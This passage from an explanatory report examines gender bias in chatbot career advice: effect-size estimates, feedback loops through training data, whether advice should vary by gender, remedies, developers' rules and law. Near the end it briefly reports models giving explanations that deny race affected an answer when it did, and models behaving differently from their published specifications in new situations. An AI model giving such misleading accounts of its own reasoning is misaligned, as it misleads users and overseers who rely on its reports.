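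The high case is hard to believe. Counsellors promoting teaching in Chile raised the share who ranked it first by only 1.25 points, and a slant in a list of suggestions would need to have more than five times that effect. The low case, one girl in 5,000, is possible but too small for any realistic trial to detect. Both cases also require all four inputs to be at the same extreme, which is unlikely. An effect between 0.1 and 1 point seems most plausible, though this range is a judgement.

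### A few messages against many years

One reason to expect a small effect is that parents and teachers influence a girl for years and do more than advise her. A parent can pay for a tutor, and a teacher's marks help decide whether she can take advanced mathematics. Parents and teachers have also shaped the interests she tells the chatbot about, so its suggestions will reflect their influence a good deal.

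In *Level-Up*, Lohre (2026) plans to estimate how much parents and pupils each influence educational choices. But every household in the trial gets a chatbot, so it can't show how families decide without one.

Brief contact can still have some effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues, in which participants did career exercises for four days, either in conversation with GPT-4o or in a journal. Those who talked to the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. This could be good for someone who had settled on a plan too early, and the trial doesn't show that anyone chose a different career. But a student who has become less sure of her plan may be easier to sway.

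A short, well-run programme can also strengthen a student's own judgement. Asri, Asri and Hoeffler tested ten hours of career exploration with over 6,000 students in urban India, most of them girls. The students planned better afterwards and gave more importance to their personal interests.

### One adviser for millions

Chatbots could have a larger overall effect than teachers because one chatbot can influence many students in the same direction. Some teachers favour boys and others favour girls, so part of their influence cancels out. If half of all teachers lowered the share of girls choosing engineering by four percentage points and the other half raised it by four, many girls would end up in a different field, but the overall share would stay the same. A chatbot that lowered every girl's chance of choosing engineering by half a point would affect each girl less, but it would lower the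 overall share by half a point.

In China, a single AI system can reach millions of students. According to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), 12.9 million people registered for the national entrance exam in 2026, and over 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025. The columnist 版君 writes in *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天* (2026) that Alibaba issued nearly 13 million AI application reports that year. If half of the 2026 candidates were girls, a fall of 0.56 percentage points would mean about 36,000 girls choosing something else in one year.

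Competition between chatbots helps only if their biases differ. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested career-negotiation advice from four leading models. The models recommended lower salary targets to women and gave flexibility and caregiving more priority, while they stressed money and advancement for men. This test concerned job candidates, but the tests of study advice also mostly found that chatbots recommended engineering more to boys than to girls. Shared training data may be one reason the models have similar biases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Bommasani and colleagues suggesting that systems with common data or components tend to fail the same people.

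Researchers call reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each hire one candidate. Each firm does better by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own method. Yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods, because independent judgements bring in more information. Similarly, a chatbot could advise each student better than her teacher would and still leave the students as a group worse off.

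Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the problem. Human judgements aren't independent either, since people share a culture and its prejudices. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and remove. A company can test its chatbot with thousands of prompts and correct it for everyone in the next version, which no school system can do with its teachers.

The objection they find most compelling is that people may stop trying things. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can make them all abandon the better option, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Dividing people into groups with separate records makes this less likely. Likewise, if hardly any women enter a field, there is little evidence of how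 well it would suit them.

The simulation assumes that everyone follows the record, but Hedden and Raghavan note that the problem shrinks when preferences vary enough or some people ignore the recommendations. In the central estimate, four girls in five don't follow the chatbot's advice, so many would still try other fields.

The chatbots' effect also depends on how much of the decision a student leaves to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers who used AI still solved problems in different ways, but the choices they left to the model converged on common defaults. A girl who asks "what should I study?" is likewise more exposed to the chatbot's default than one who asks how chemistry compares with physics. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that Chinese education experts fear a surge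 in similar applications.

### What advice would she get otherwise?

Students may give a chatbot's advice more weight because it seems impartial. A chatbot has no obvious stake in a girl's choice of career, unlike a father who wants her to take over the family pharmacy. A supporter quoted by Education Week calls it "sort of dispassionate advice". But few students in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions, so the extra weight may be small.

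Chatbots' advice could matter more for students who have nobody else to ask. Families in China now turn to AI for advice that, according to He, once came from teachers, relatives and consultants. According to the 版君 column, individual consulting costs 12,999 to 18,999 yuan, and many students from villages and small towns have parents who can't advise them. A follow rate of 20% may be too low for these students. But they also have the most to gain from free information about courses and entry requirements, even if the suggestions are slightly slanted.

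For other girls, the alternative to the chatbot is a person who may be more biased, so the estimate should use the difference between the two. If a girl's teacher would have shifted her suggestions away from STEM by 15 points and the chatbot shifts them by 10, the third input becomes −5. With the other central inputs unchanged, the share of girls choosing STEM would rise by 0.28 points, so a slanted chatbot can narrow the gender gap if it replaces a more slanted adviser. This is a real possibility, since the plans that students wrote without AI for Hossain and colleagues were already slanted.

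### When advice becomes training data

The estimate covers one group of students, but their choices could affect the advice later students get. If chatbots lead fewer women to study engineering, fewer women engineers will appear in employment statistics, biographies and staff pages. Developers train later models on such text, and those models may then suggest engineering to girls even less often.

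A simple equation shows how far this could go. Let h be women's share of a field without chatbots, and a the weight of chatbot advice in students' choices, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (it decides everything). Let b be the ratio of the share the model suggests to the existing share. If women make up 25% of a field and b is 0.8, the model gives advice as if the right figure were 20%. When women's current share is s, their share in the next round is:

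next share = (1 − a)h + a × b × s

The share stops changing when the next share equals the current one. Solving for that point gives:

s* = (1 − a)h / (1 − ab)

With h = 25% and b = 0.8, the share settles at 24.5% if the weight a is 0.1 and at 20.8% if a is 0.5. When a is 0.1, almost the whole fall happens in the first round, and the loop adds only about 0.04 points to it. When a is 0.5, the share drops to 22.5% in the first round, then to 21.5% and 21.1% in the next two, so the loop adds considerably to the original effect.

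In the central estimate, multiplying the shares of girls who ask (0.40), whose gender the chatbot knows (0.70) and who follow its advice (0.20) gives a small weight, a = 0.056. Women's share then settles at 24.7%. This is a rough calculation, because the estimate concerns the share of girls who choose a field, while the equation concerns women's share of that field. Still, it suggests that the loop has little effect unless students come to rely on chatbots much more.

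### Does the loop amplify the bias or leave it alone?

The result depends heavily on b. If b is exactly 1, the model reproduces the existing share, and s* equals h however many students follow the advice. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Data Feedback Loops* about models that learn from a mixture of human and model-made data. In their example, pictures of women in healthcare could show either a doctor or a nurse, and the collection has twice as many nurses. The imbalance grows if a model always picks the more likely label, because it then labels every new picture "nurse", but it stays stable if the model picks "nurse" two thirds of the time.

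A chatbot that always lists the five most likely degrees for a girl is closer to the first model. It can exaggerate a modest difference between girls and boys even if it has learned the true proportions.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how much the bias can grow. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, and each new model departs from the bias in its training data by at most δ. The total departure then never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m, which is twice δ if people and the model contribute equally.

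The share of AI text on the web gives a rough idea of the current mixture. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. If 24% of new training examples came from models, the limit would be about 1.3 times δ. The real mixture may differ, because people also contribute to edited pages and developers choose which pages to use. AI text is also less common on government and university sites, which have much of the reliable career information.

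It is unclear whether b is below 1. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open model OLMo 3 write stories about people in various jobs. When the model had to assume a person's gender, it chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, except in heavily male jobs. If b were 1.2 in career advice, women's share would settle above 25% (at 31% if a = 0.5). But writing a story about a woman in a job is different from recommending that job to a girl, and engineering may be one of the heavily male jobs where the pattern doesn't hold.

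Other feedback loops can run out of control. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that uses past crime records to send a police officer to one of two areas. The officer records crime only where the software sends them, so each visit can make another visit to the same area more likely. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the software eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate. Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they also come from the area the officer isn't visiting, but they don't remove it.

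In the equation for s*, h acts similarly to those reports, because some students in every round choose without the chatbot, which keeps women's share from falling to zero. A girl can't accept a suggestion she never sees, so if a company trained its chatbot mainly on which suggestions girls accept, the situation would be closer to the policing example.

A laboratory experiment shows that training a model on text from an earlier model can increase gender bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies and then repeatedly on biographies it had partly written itself. They measured how unequally it recognised the occupations of men and women. After five rounds, this gap had risen from 13.18 to 19.38. The model had also become better at predicting its training text, so a developer who watched only that measure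 would have missed the problem.

The result was less consistent when the biographies were generated another way. The gap rose to 18.82 in the second round but was back to 13.45 by the fifth, when the model had also become much worse at recognising occupations. Proskurina and colleagues cite research showing that enough human-written data can prevent or reduce this kind of decline. The model was also tiny by current standards.

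There is also partial evidence that chatbots and their users influence each other in a loop that narrows the range of ideas. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the concepts in real chats became less varied when new model versions were released, but this finding doesn't concern gender or careers.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats h as fixed, though women's share of many fields would change without chatbots. It also gives every student the same a, though a girl whose mother is an engineer may ignore advice that another girl follows. Developers can raise or lower b with every new version. The equation also leaves out classmates' choices, which may strengthen or weaken the effect, and the limited number of university places. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) applies a similar averaging model to writing style. It also considers personalised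 models, which can preserve variety under some conditions. A chatbot that based its advice on each girl's marks and interests might do the same for careers.

The equation's most serious omission may be timing. It assumes that the model's advice is based on women's current share, but much of the training text describes people who chose their careers decades ago. Suppose that women's share would have risen from 25% to 35% without chatbots, while the advice is still based on the old figure. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the share would be 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 25 = 33.5%, or 1.5 points lower than without chatbots. With up-to-date information, the first-round loss would be only 0.7 points. Even with b = 1, the outdated figure alone would lower the share by one point.

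## Should advice ever differ by gender, and what reduces unwanted differences?

A company can change the advice its chatbot gives millions of students with one update, so it has to decide what the chatbot should do when it can tell a student is a girl. The chatbot could ignore her gender, use it to guess what she may like, or counter stereotypes. It could also ask about her interests first and mention gender only where the relevant facts differ by gender.

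### The same answer for everyone

The simplest rule is that two students who write the same thing should get the same advice. Under this rule, no girl loses an option because of her gender, and anyone can use a matched-prompt test to check whether the company follows it. The rule also doesn't require people to agree on how many women should be engineers.

But advice can be the same for everyone and still be poor. The neutral assistant in the career-plan experiment suggested mostly male-majority jobs to both men and women. Hossain and colleagues conclude that leaving gender out of the instructions "does not eliminate occupational bias but merely flattens it".

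Some facts also depend on gender. A scholarship for women in engineering is useful only to female students. In Finland, men have to do military or civilian service, which can affect when they start a degree. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has concentrated too much on identical treatment, which can mean ignoring past discrimination and other legitimate reasons to treat groups differently. It also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed.

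### Gender as a clue to interests

When nothing else is known about a student, their gender gives some information about their likely interests. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined data from the manuals of 47 interest questionnaires, with 503,188 respondents. On a scale from working with things to working with people, men leaned towards things and women towards people, with averages 0.93 standard deviations apart. The gap was larger for interest in engineering (1.11) and much smaller for science (0.36) and mathematics (0.34).

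A gap of 0.93 is large by the standards of psychology, but the two groups still overlap a lot. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the man leans more towards things in about 74% of randomly chosen pairs of a man and a woman. For interest in mathematics, the man scores higher in only about 60% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected if there were no gap.

Gender is also a poor guide to interest in STEM as a whole. *All STEM fields are not created equal* (Su and Rounds, 2015) found gaps in interest of 0.83 to 1.21 in favour of men in engineering fields, but gaps in favour of women in the social sciences (0.33) and medical services (0.40). The share of women in a field matched these interests and was unrelated to how much mathematical ability the field requires. Even by this evidence, a chatbot that suggested every science less often to girls would match their interests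 poorly.

Teenagers' plans show a similar pattern. The Institute for Family Studies' *Sex Differences in Adolescents' Occupational Desires Are Universal* describes an international comparison in which, in every country, more girls than boys wanted a people-oriented job. Five boys wanted a STEM job that mainly involves things for every girl who did. The institute is an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, but its article presents the researchers' own results.

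The argument for using gender is that a chatbot has to guess when a student writes only "what should I study?", and its guess will be right more often if it uses all the available information. But the most likely suggestion isn't always the most useful one. A 16-year-old girl has almost certainly heard of nursing and teaching, so she learns little from seeing them on a list, even if they would suit her.

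Advice based on averages also fails people who differ from the average. In Plan International's test, ChatGPT warned only girls about eating disorders. The researchers said this could reinforce the mistaken belief that eating disorders mainly affect girls, Demokraatti reports. A boy with an eating disorder would get no warning, and a boy who would make a good nurse might never see nursing suggested.

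### How much of the difference is learned?

The average gap in interests doesn't show what causes it. In *People vs. Things*, Stewart-Williams cites Kuhn and Wolter's finding that boys already leaned towards things and girls towards people at ages 13 to 15, before they entered the apprenticeship system. He concludes that discrimination by employers can't be the only explanation, which seems right. But parents, teachers and friends may also have shaped these interests by age 13, and the Chinese study of randomly assigned classes showed that children pick up beliefs about girls and mathematics from one another.

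The international comparison is an argument against a purely social explanation. The ratio of five boys to one girl was even larger in countries with more gender equality, where one might expect social pressure to be weaker. But equal rights and pay don't necessarily remove stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Teenagers in rich countries may also feel freer to choose a job that fits their idea of themselves, because most jobs pay enough to live on. The Institute for Family Studies adds that the difference in interests goes back at least a century. That fits a biological cause, but expectations about men's and women's work have lasted at least as long.

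Some critics doubt that the questionnaires' labels describe what they measure. *Interests, Gender, and Science*, a commentary in a psychology journal, calls "things versus people" an inaccurate and misleading description, and argues that some scales combine activities too varied to share one name. Some jobs, such as surgery, involve both things and people. Su and colleagues found that the average gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 standard deviations depending on the questionnaire, and that some ways of choosing questions reduce it substantially.

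Morris (2016), in *Vocational Interests in the United States*, used a sample more than twice as large, with over 1.2 million Americans aged 14 to 63 who completed the same questionnaire between 2005 and 2014. A sample of that size gives a very precise estimate of the gap, but because each person answered only once, the data can't separate what people were born with from what they learned.

The evidence on average gender differences in interests fits a mixture of innate and social causes, and nobody has convincingly measured the share of each. This matters less for a chatbot's advice than the intensity of the debate suggests, because even an entirely innate average difference wouldn't reveal what a particular girl likes. If she learned to love languages from her grandmother, that interest is still real.

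### What gender adds once she has stated her interests

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how quickly gender loses its value as a clue:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the guess is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a chatbot guesses whether a student is "technical", defined here as leaning further towards things than the midpoint between the average girl and the average boy. With the gap of 0.93 that Su and colleagues found, 68% of boys and 32% of girls are technical. The odds of being technical are therefore 68 to 32, or 2.1, for a boy and 32 to 68, or 0.47, for a girl.

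The student then mentions building robots at weekends. If 16% of technical students and 1% of the others would write this, whatever their gender, the remark multiplies the odds that the student is technical by 16. A girl's odds rise to 7.5, a probability of 7.5 ÷ 8.5 = 88%. Next, the student says that physics is a favourite subject, which we assume is five times as common among technical students.

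| What the chatbot knows | Boy is technical | Girl is technical | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| Gender and robots | 97% | 88% | 9 |
| Gender, robots and physics | 99% | 97% | 2 |

After two sentences about her interests, her gender adds almost no information. The figures for robots and physics are invented, and the two hobbies tend to go together, so the second remark would add somewhat less in practice. The calculation also assumes that girls and boys with the same interest are equally likely to mention it. If some boys talk about robots mainly because their friends do, the remark is weaker evidence from a boy, and the gap would shrink faster.

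Gender could still help predict a more distant outcome, such as whether the student will be working as an engineer at 30. Some girls who would enjoy engineering get discouraged along the way, and a model that has learned this might lower its estimate even for a girl who builds robots. The lower estimate could be more accurate but lead to worse advice, because the risk of discouragement is a reason to help her rather than suggest another career.

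### Pushing back against stereotypes

A chatbot that only matches suggestions to a girl's stated interests passes on the influences that shaped them, including any bias from her teachers. Supporters of a more active approach can point to visits by women scientists to French schools, which led more girls to enrol in selective science programmes. A chatbot could offer similar encouragement to millions of students at very little cost.

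Suggesting engineering to a girl because she is a girl still makes the advice depend on her gender. A girl who has thought carefully and wants to be a midwife may find the suggestion as irritating as her mother may have found being told to learn to type. A push that is harmless from one visiting scientist matters more when it comes from a system that talks to millions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, warns that Claude's nudging people towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". This concern applies to campaigning against stereotypes as much as to reinforcing them.

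Efforts to reduce gender differences also risk treating care work as a failure. The STEM Magnitude gives a list of five nursing and teaching degrees a score of zero. If a company trained its chatbot to even out such scores by raising the girls', the chatbot would learn to avoid suggesting nursing and teaching. Nursing often pays less than engineering, and a student should know that before she chooses. But hospitals need nurses, and many people find the work worthwhile. A consistent campaign against stereotypes would put as much effort into suggesting nursing to boys as engineering to girls, but LLYC's results suggest models rarely suggest nursing to boys. If a chatbot encourages only girls to consider jobs usually held by the other sex, both girls and boys may conclude that men's jobs are better.

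Milder versions avoid most of these problems. A chatbot can correct a false belief, for instance when a girl with high marks writes that she can't do maths, or a boy writes that men don't become nurses. It can also compare a girl's interests with those of other girls, as some interest questionnaires do. With the gap of 1.11 for engineering, a girl exactly as interested as the average boy scores higher than about 87% of girls, and telling her so may make her take the interest seriously. This uses her gender, but it draws attention to an interest she has expressed herself and doesn't remove anything from her list.

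### Asking first and listing widely

A good human adviser who knows nothing about a student usually asks questions. A chatbot could also ask which subjects she enjoys, how her marks compare, what she does in her free time and whether she can afford to move away, then offer a broad list of suggestions with a reason for each. It would mention gender only where gender changes the facts.

Developers already have something similar for homework. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a study mode that asks guiding questions and works through a problem step by step instead of simply giving the solution. Guiding questions seem at least as well suited to helping a student decide what to study as to helping with an algebra problem.

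The chatbot often wouldn't need the student's gender. It could tell everyone interested in engineering that some scholarships are open only to women. This would give girls the information they need and take boys only a few seconds to read.

Judging when gender is relevant may be harder for a model than this example suggests. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests ten models with two scores. One measures how well a model recognises when treating groups differently is justified. The other measures whether the model can tell when a person's group should influence its judgement, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it always can. A model that always treated girls and boys differently might do well on the first score and badly on the second. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which introduced both scores, reports that first attempts to improve the second were unpromising. It suggests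 building more human judgement into models, such as a rule that favours a group only in occupations where it is underrepresented.

Some students will find the questions tiresome, and others won't be able to answer them. A 15-year-old who asks what to do with her life may have no idea what she likes. The chatbot could then start with a broad, provisional list and ask which suggestions appeal to her. Her answers will still partly reflect what parents and teachers have told her. Including a few options she hasn't hinted at would help offset that influence, without assuming that the chatbot knows her mind better than she does.

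This approach seems the easiest of the four to defend. It keeps the useful part of each of the others, and a student who dislikes a suggestion can see the reason for it and object.

### Asking for details and changing the instructions

Getting students to describe themselves is the best-supported remedy, because detailed descriptions reduced the average bias in the American counselling test by more than half. But researchers wrote those descriptions, and they didn't test whether a chatbot's questions would draw out the same information or whether girls and boys with similar interests would answer in the same way. Details also don't always help, as shown by the women with engineering backgrounds who still got social-policy suggestions.

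Adding an instruction to the system prompt is easier, because a school or app developer can do it without access to the model's inner workings, but results vary. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, cites research suggesting that asking a model to explain its reasoning can reduce bias. It also cites research on telling models to correct their own bias, which found that success depends on the model's size and how much it was trained on human ratings. Neither kind of research concerned advice to students. Models have also produced explanations denying that a person's race affected an answer when it did, so a fair-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the advice is unbiased.

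*Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) replaces hand-written instructions with a program that searches for phrases that reduce gender bias when added to a prompt. The program discards phrases that don't work and uses the rest to develop better instructions. The search needs full access to a model, but the resulting instructions also work with models that outsiders can use only through an app or API. The paper was partly a response to a common problem: hand-written instructions can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In career advice, the equivalent would be suggestions too cautious to be useful.

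Changing the temperature is not a promising alternative, since it made little difference in the Italian tests.

A more direct method is to combine the answers for both genders. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used questions that real people had asked about education, jobs, money and health, and compared how much information three models gave to women and to men. It found no significant difference within each subject area as a whole. The answers to individual questions often differed, but some favoured women and others men, so the differences largely cancelled out. When the researchers had the model merge the woman's and the man's answers, the merged answer contained more information than either original in 78% of cases.

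Merging two slanted lists would give a student one wider list. This is probably the most promising untried remedy for career advice, but the chatbot has to do about three times the work for each question, and merging can't add a field that is missing from both lists.

### Hiding names

A school app can easily leave students' names out of the system prompt and has little reason to include them. But this would help less in languages like Italian, where grammatical endings alone produced most of the gap. Software could rewrite each message without gendered endings before the model receives it, though nobody seems to have tested this for career advice. The rewriting would have to avoid markers such as the asterisk, which didn't make the Italian prompts neutral.

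If the app hid hobbies, it would lose some of the best information about what a student enjoys, so hiding names works best as a supplement to asking about interests.

### Further training

Companies can also train the model itself to be less biased. In 2024, OpenAI measured a large drop in bias from this training, the largest effect measured for any remedy in realistic conversations.

Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, applied direct preference optimisation to Chinese text. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the less biased answer relative to the other. A company could build such pairs from students' questions, but someone would first have to decide which of two lists of career suggestions is less biased. A person who wants identical lists for girls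 and boys would choose differently from one who wants more girls in engineering.

A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. *LFTF* (2025) looks for the parameters most closely related to gender bias and retrains only those. The researchers measure success by whether "male" and "female" words become equally likely as the next word in a sentence. They also test the model on sentences that contain a hint about someone's gender, to check that it still understands words like "she".

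Training that equalizes the odds of the next word does not necessarily equalize advice, so a company that uses it would need to check its effect on the actual lists of degrees the chatbot suggests.

### Routine audits

Matched-prompt tests don't reduce bias by themselves, but without them a company can't know whether anything else has worked. They are also cheap. For a given pair of percentages, the number of lists needed for each gender is roughly

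n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of boys' and girls' lists that include engineering, and the constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the shares are 50% and 40%, n is about 385 lists for each gender. To detect a gap of two percentage points (50% and 48%), the company needs about 9,800 lists for each gender. Software can collect these automatically.

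The formula assumes independent answers, so the company should vary the wording and the students' profiles instead of sending one prompt thousands of times. It should also include paraphrased prompts as a control, check for changes between medicine and nursing, and look at individual questions as well as averages.

Outside audits such as Plan International's are a useful check on the company's own, especially when the auditors publish their prompts and counts. The company can then reproduce the results, and others can see whether the next model does better.

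### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules that developers and users can't override. Under that rule, models should treat similar cases alike and avoid stereotypes, including those they may have picked up from training data. This is closest to giving everyone the same answer, but the words "similar cases" still allow advice to vary with a student's interests.

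OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to provide information on important topics and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. Its examples are legal, medical and financial matters. They don't include choosing a degree, although that choice can affect someone's income for decades.

Teenagers have had additional protection since December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting safety first, encouraging support from people offline, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being transparent. If the company isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the version for under-18s. Neither the post nor the under-18 tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card mention career advice or gender stereotypes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified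 how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and made other small changes.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Askell and colleagues list "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values Claude should weigh, along with people's right to make their own decisions. They want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and volunteer information a user would probably want. For a girl interested in engineering, that could mean listing a wide range of degrees and mentioning the scholarship.

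Companies publish rules for how their models should behave, but the advice a student gets doesn't always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. One reason is that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes.

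### What the law expects of human advisers

Human advisers in many countries have more specific duties. In the United States, the regulations under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, forbid schools that receive federal money to discriminate by sex in counselling. Schools may use different counselling materials for girls and boys only if the materials cover the same occupations and are essential to eliminate sex bias. If a class contains far more of one sex than the other, the school must make sure biased counselling isn't the cause.

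Schools in England must provide careers guidance that is impartial and that the adviser believes is in the pupil's best interests. Under the Gatsby Benchmarks, the framework for careers guidance in English schools, schools should also challenge stereotypical thinking. An adviser therefore has to broaden a girl's ideas without pushing her towards a particular job, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a chatbot. But these duties apply to schools, so they do not cover the advice a girl gets from ChatGPT at home.

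### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, and education is one of the areas it covers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which a company offers it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives an example from finance, where the rules cover systems "intended to be used" to judge whether someone is creditworthy.

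In education, the high-risk list covers systems for deciding admissions or assigning students to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive within a school or college, and detecting cheating in tests. A general chatbot that suggests degrees to a student at home almost certainly falls outside the education rules because it has none of these purposes. A system that sorts pupils into academic and vocational tracks would be covered, and a school that used a general chatbot for this might take on the duties of a provider, including checks for bias. An app that schools buy to suggest subjects is harder to classify, because its status depends on whether it judges the pupil's level or only offers ideas.

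Even where the rules apply, they will not take effect until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted for a delay on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments are now in force.

The same amendments give companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. That should help more with ethnic bias than gender bias, because EU data protection law treats ethnicity, but not gender, as especially sensitive. Companies can already run a matched-prompt test with invented students, because it requires no personal data.
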